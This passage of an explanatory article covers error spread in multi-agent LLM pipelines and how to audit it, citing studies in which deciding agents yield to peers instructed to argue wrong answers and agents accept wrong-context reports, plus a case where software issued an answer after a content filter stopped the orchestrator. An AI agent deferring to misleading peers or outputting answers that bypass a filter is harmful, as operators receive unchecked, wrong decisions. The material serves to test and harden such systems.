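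How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a false claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10 to 16 percent of agents on average. A team with limited resources should therefore check the coordinator and any summarising agents first.

These experiments probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread. The false claim was in an agent's system-level instructions, which models generally learn to follow. A mistake in another agent's message would carry less authority, especially if agents could check it.

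Xie and colleagues also propose a log that breaks messages into claims and records where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. Their software can build this log from old messages, so a team can use it in an audit without changing the running system. In the payment outage, a team could use it to trace four agents' belief that no release had happened to one line in one summary.

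#### When the deciding agent follows its peers

A pipeline can also lose a right answer at the last step. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* tested an agent that made the final decision after reading answers from five peers, and varied how many of those peers were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy dropped sharply when three of the five were misleading. When all five were misleading, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10 percent.

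Longer arguments and arguments from more capable models were more persuasive. Most of the models tested are old, and peers that deliberately argue for a wrong answer are a harsher test than peers that make honest mistakes. However, a reasoning model showed a similar weakness. A team can test its own deciding agent by giving it the same evidence with and without the peers' verdicts. If the agent is more accurate without the verdicts, the software should give it only the evidence.

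### Where the comparison with insects breaks down

Agents in a pipeline often do different parts of one task, so unlike bees or ants choosing a nest, they may have no shared options to vote on. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models such a task as one that fails if any undetected error reaches the final output.

Adding agents can correct errors when they vote on the same question, but it creates more chances for error when they divide a task. If five agents each have an independent 10 percent chance of making a mistake, a majority vote on the same question is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. If each agent instead does a different part of a task that needs all five parts, the task fails 41 percent of the time. A coordinator that catches three-quarters of the mistakes would reduce this to 12 percent.

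Quorums and cross-inhibition help little with the divided task, because only one agent has worked on each part. The designer has to check each part or have two agents do the most important parts independently. Unlike a scout bee, which hardly alters a hollow tree by inspecting it, an agent can also change what it is investigating, as the one that renamed its account did.

Kim and colleagues used records of agents' runs to estimate how much different designs amplified errors relative to a single agent, which they set at 1. The factor was 17.2 for agents that worked independently, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for a mixture of debate and central control, and 4.4 for an orchestrator. The failure rate of independent agents was only about 1.2 times that of a single agent (63 percent versus 53 percent), so these factors should not be read as ratios of failure rates.

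The amplification factor did not significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other design features. The orchestrated groups had the lowest factor of any group design but succeeded only about as often as a single agent overall. An auditor should therefore count failed tasks as well as errors in messages, since some errors never affect the result.

### Tests on 2026 frontier agents

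*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models detect faulty contributions from another agent. In each of 1,000 tasks, a main agent had to work out which of three candidates, if any, met a set of conditions and then calculate a figure. Several other agents held the necessary facts in private records.

Each task had four versions. In one, all colleagues were reliable. In the other three, one colleague initially gave information for the wrong context, gave an incomplete answer or failed to reply. The main agent could always get the right information by asking again. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 13 models.

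| Main agent | Reliable | Wrong context | Incomplete | No first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Qwen4-Max | 98.2% | 85.1% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |

In one wrong-context task, a colleague reported a failed clearance check from April when the decision depended on the March check. Claude Opus 5 followed up in 91 percent of such tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 47 percent, although both were almost always right when their colleagues were reliable. A team that tests its agents only with reliable colleagues could easily miss this difference.

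Noticing the problem was often the hardest part. When the researchers told the main agent what was wrong and how to correct it, four of six models came close to their normal accuracy on wrong-context tasks, but the other two still did much worse. A simple precaution would be to require every report to state the date, system and unit it refers to, and to have software check these against the request.

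Missing replies were easier to notice but caused delays. GPT-5.6 Sol needed an average of 5.0 rounds instead of 2.2, and it spent about 1.5 of the extra rounds waiting without making a new request. When three colleagues failed in different ways within one task, accuracy fell to between 6 and 45 percent across six models. These results show that capable agents can accept a plausible report about the wrong thing, but they do not predict failure rates in ordinary use because the colleagues followed scripts and the tasks were artificial.

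### A worked audit

Suppose the auditor replays 200 past outages with known causes, using the five agents. The software stores every answer, first and later, with its time, as it does when calibrating a stopping rule, and also stores the evidence each agent saw.

An auditor needs a record of which component wrote the final answer, because without it they could blame the agents' reasoning for a software fault. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one system and found that in 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the orchestrator and the surrounding software had then issued an answer that no agent had given.

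The auditor then compares the majority of the first answers with the final decision.

| First majority | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right in 140 outages | 130 | 10 |
| Wrong or absent in 60 outages | 16 | 44 |

Accuracy rose from 70 percent before discussion to 73 percent after it. The discussion corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 10 right ones. If discussion were equally likely to correct or spoil a decision, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so these results don't show that discussion helps. The team would need more cases to find out, or could use the first vote and save the time and tokens.

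The 54 wrong decisions need different remedies. In 10, the group abandoned a correct majority, so the team could require a new check before an agent changes its vote. Suppose that in another 21, at least one agent had the right answer at first but failed to persuade the others. For these, the team could have software or a separate agent test minority answers before the group commits. Suppose also that no agent had the right answer in the remaining 23. Neither change would help much there, because the agents need different evidence or a different model.

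The auditor tests whether message order affects the decision by replaying the discussions with the same first answers in reverse order. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reversing the order of two sides' arguments changed a model judge's decision in 11 to 58 percent of trials. *When Order Matters* (2026) uses a similar test for debates, reversing the speaking order while keeping the models and questions the same. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* warns that even a slight preference for the top of a list could tip a large group.

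Models also vary from run to run, so the auditor needs a second replay in the original order. If 12 of the 200 decisions change in that replay and 36 change when the order is reversed, order probably affects about 24 decisions, or 12 percent. The software could then shuffle the messages separately for each agent, or send the order-dependent cases to an engineer.

The recorded times show whether slow agents delay the group. If the third matching vote usually arrives after 40 seconds and the fifth after four minutes, a quorum of three would remove most of the wait. Before making that change, the auditor should check whether the slowest agents are also the most accurate.

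If the auditor suspects from the logs that errors come from an earlier step, they can plant a known mistake there and compare the run with an otherwise identical one without it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used such pairs in *From Local Errors to System Failures* to measure how each agent passes on or reduces an error. They then used these measurements to predict how strongly different systems would react to planted errors. The predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the individual agents' responses.

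Yu and colleagues then gave retrieved documents to the agent that seemed to need them most. Compared with no retrieval, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points and token use rose by 16 percent. Some of this gain would probably have occurred whichever agent received the documents, so a team should also try giving them to a different agent for comparison.

After choosing a remedy, the team should change one thing at a time and repeat the audit on outages it did not use for the diagnosis. If the team requires a new log query before any agent changes its vote, spoiled decisions should fall below the earlier rate of about 10 in 200. The team also has to recount the corrected decisions, because the rule may make agents as slow to abandon wrong answers as right ones.
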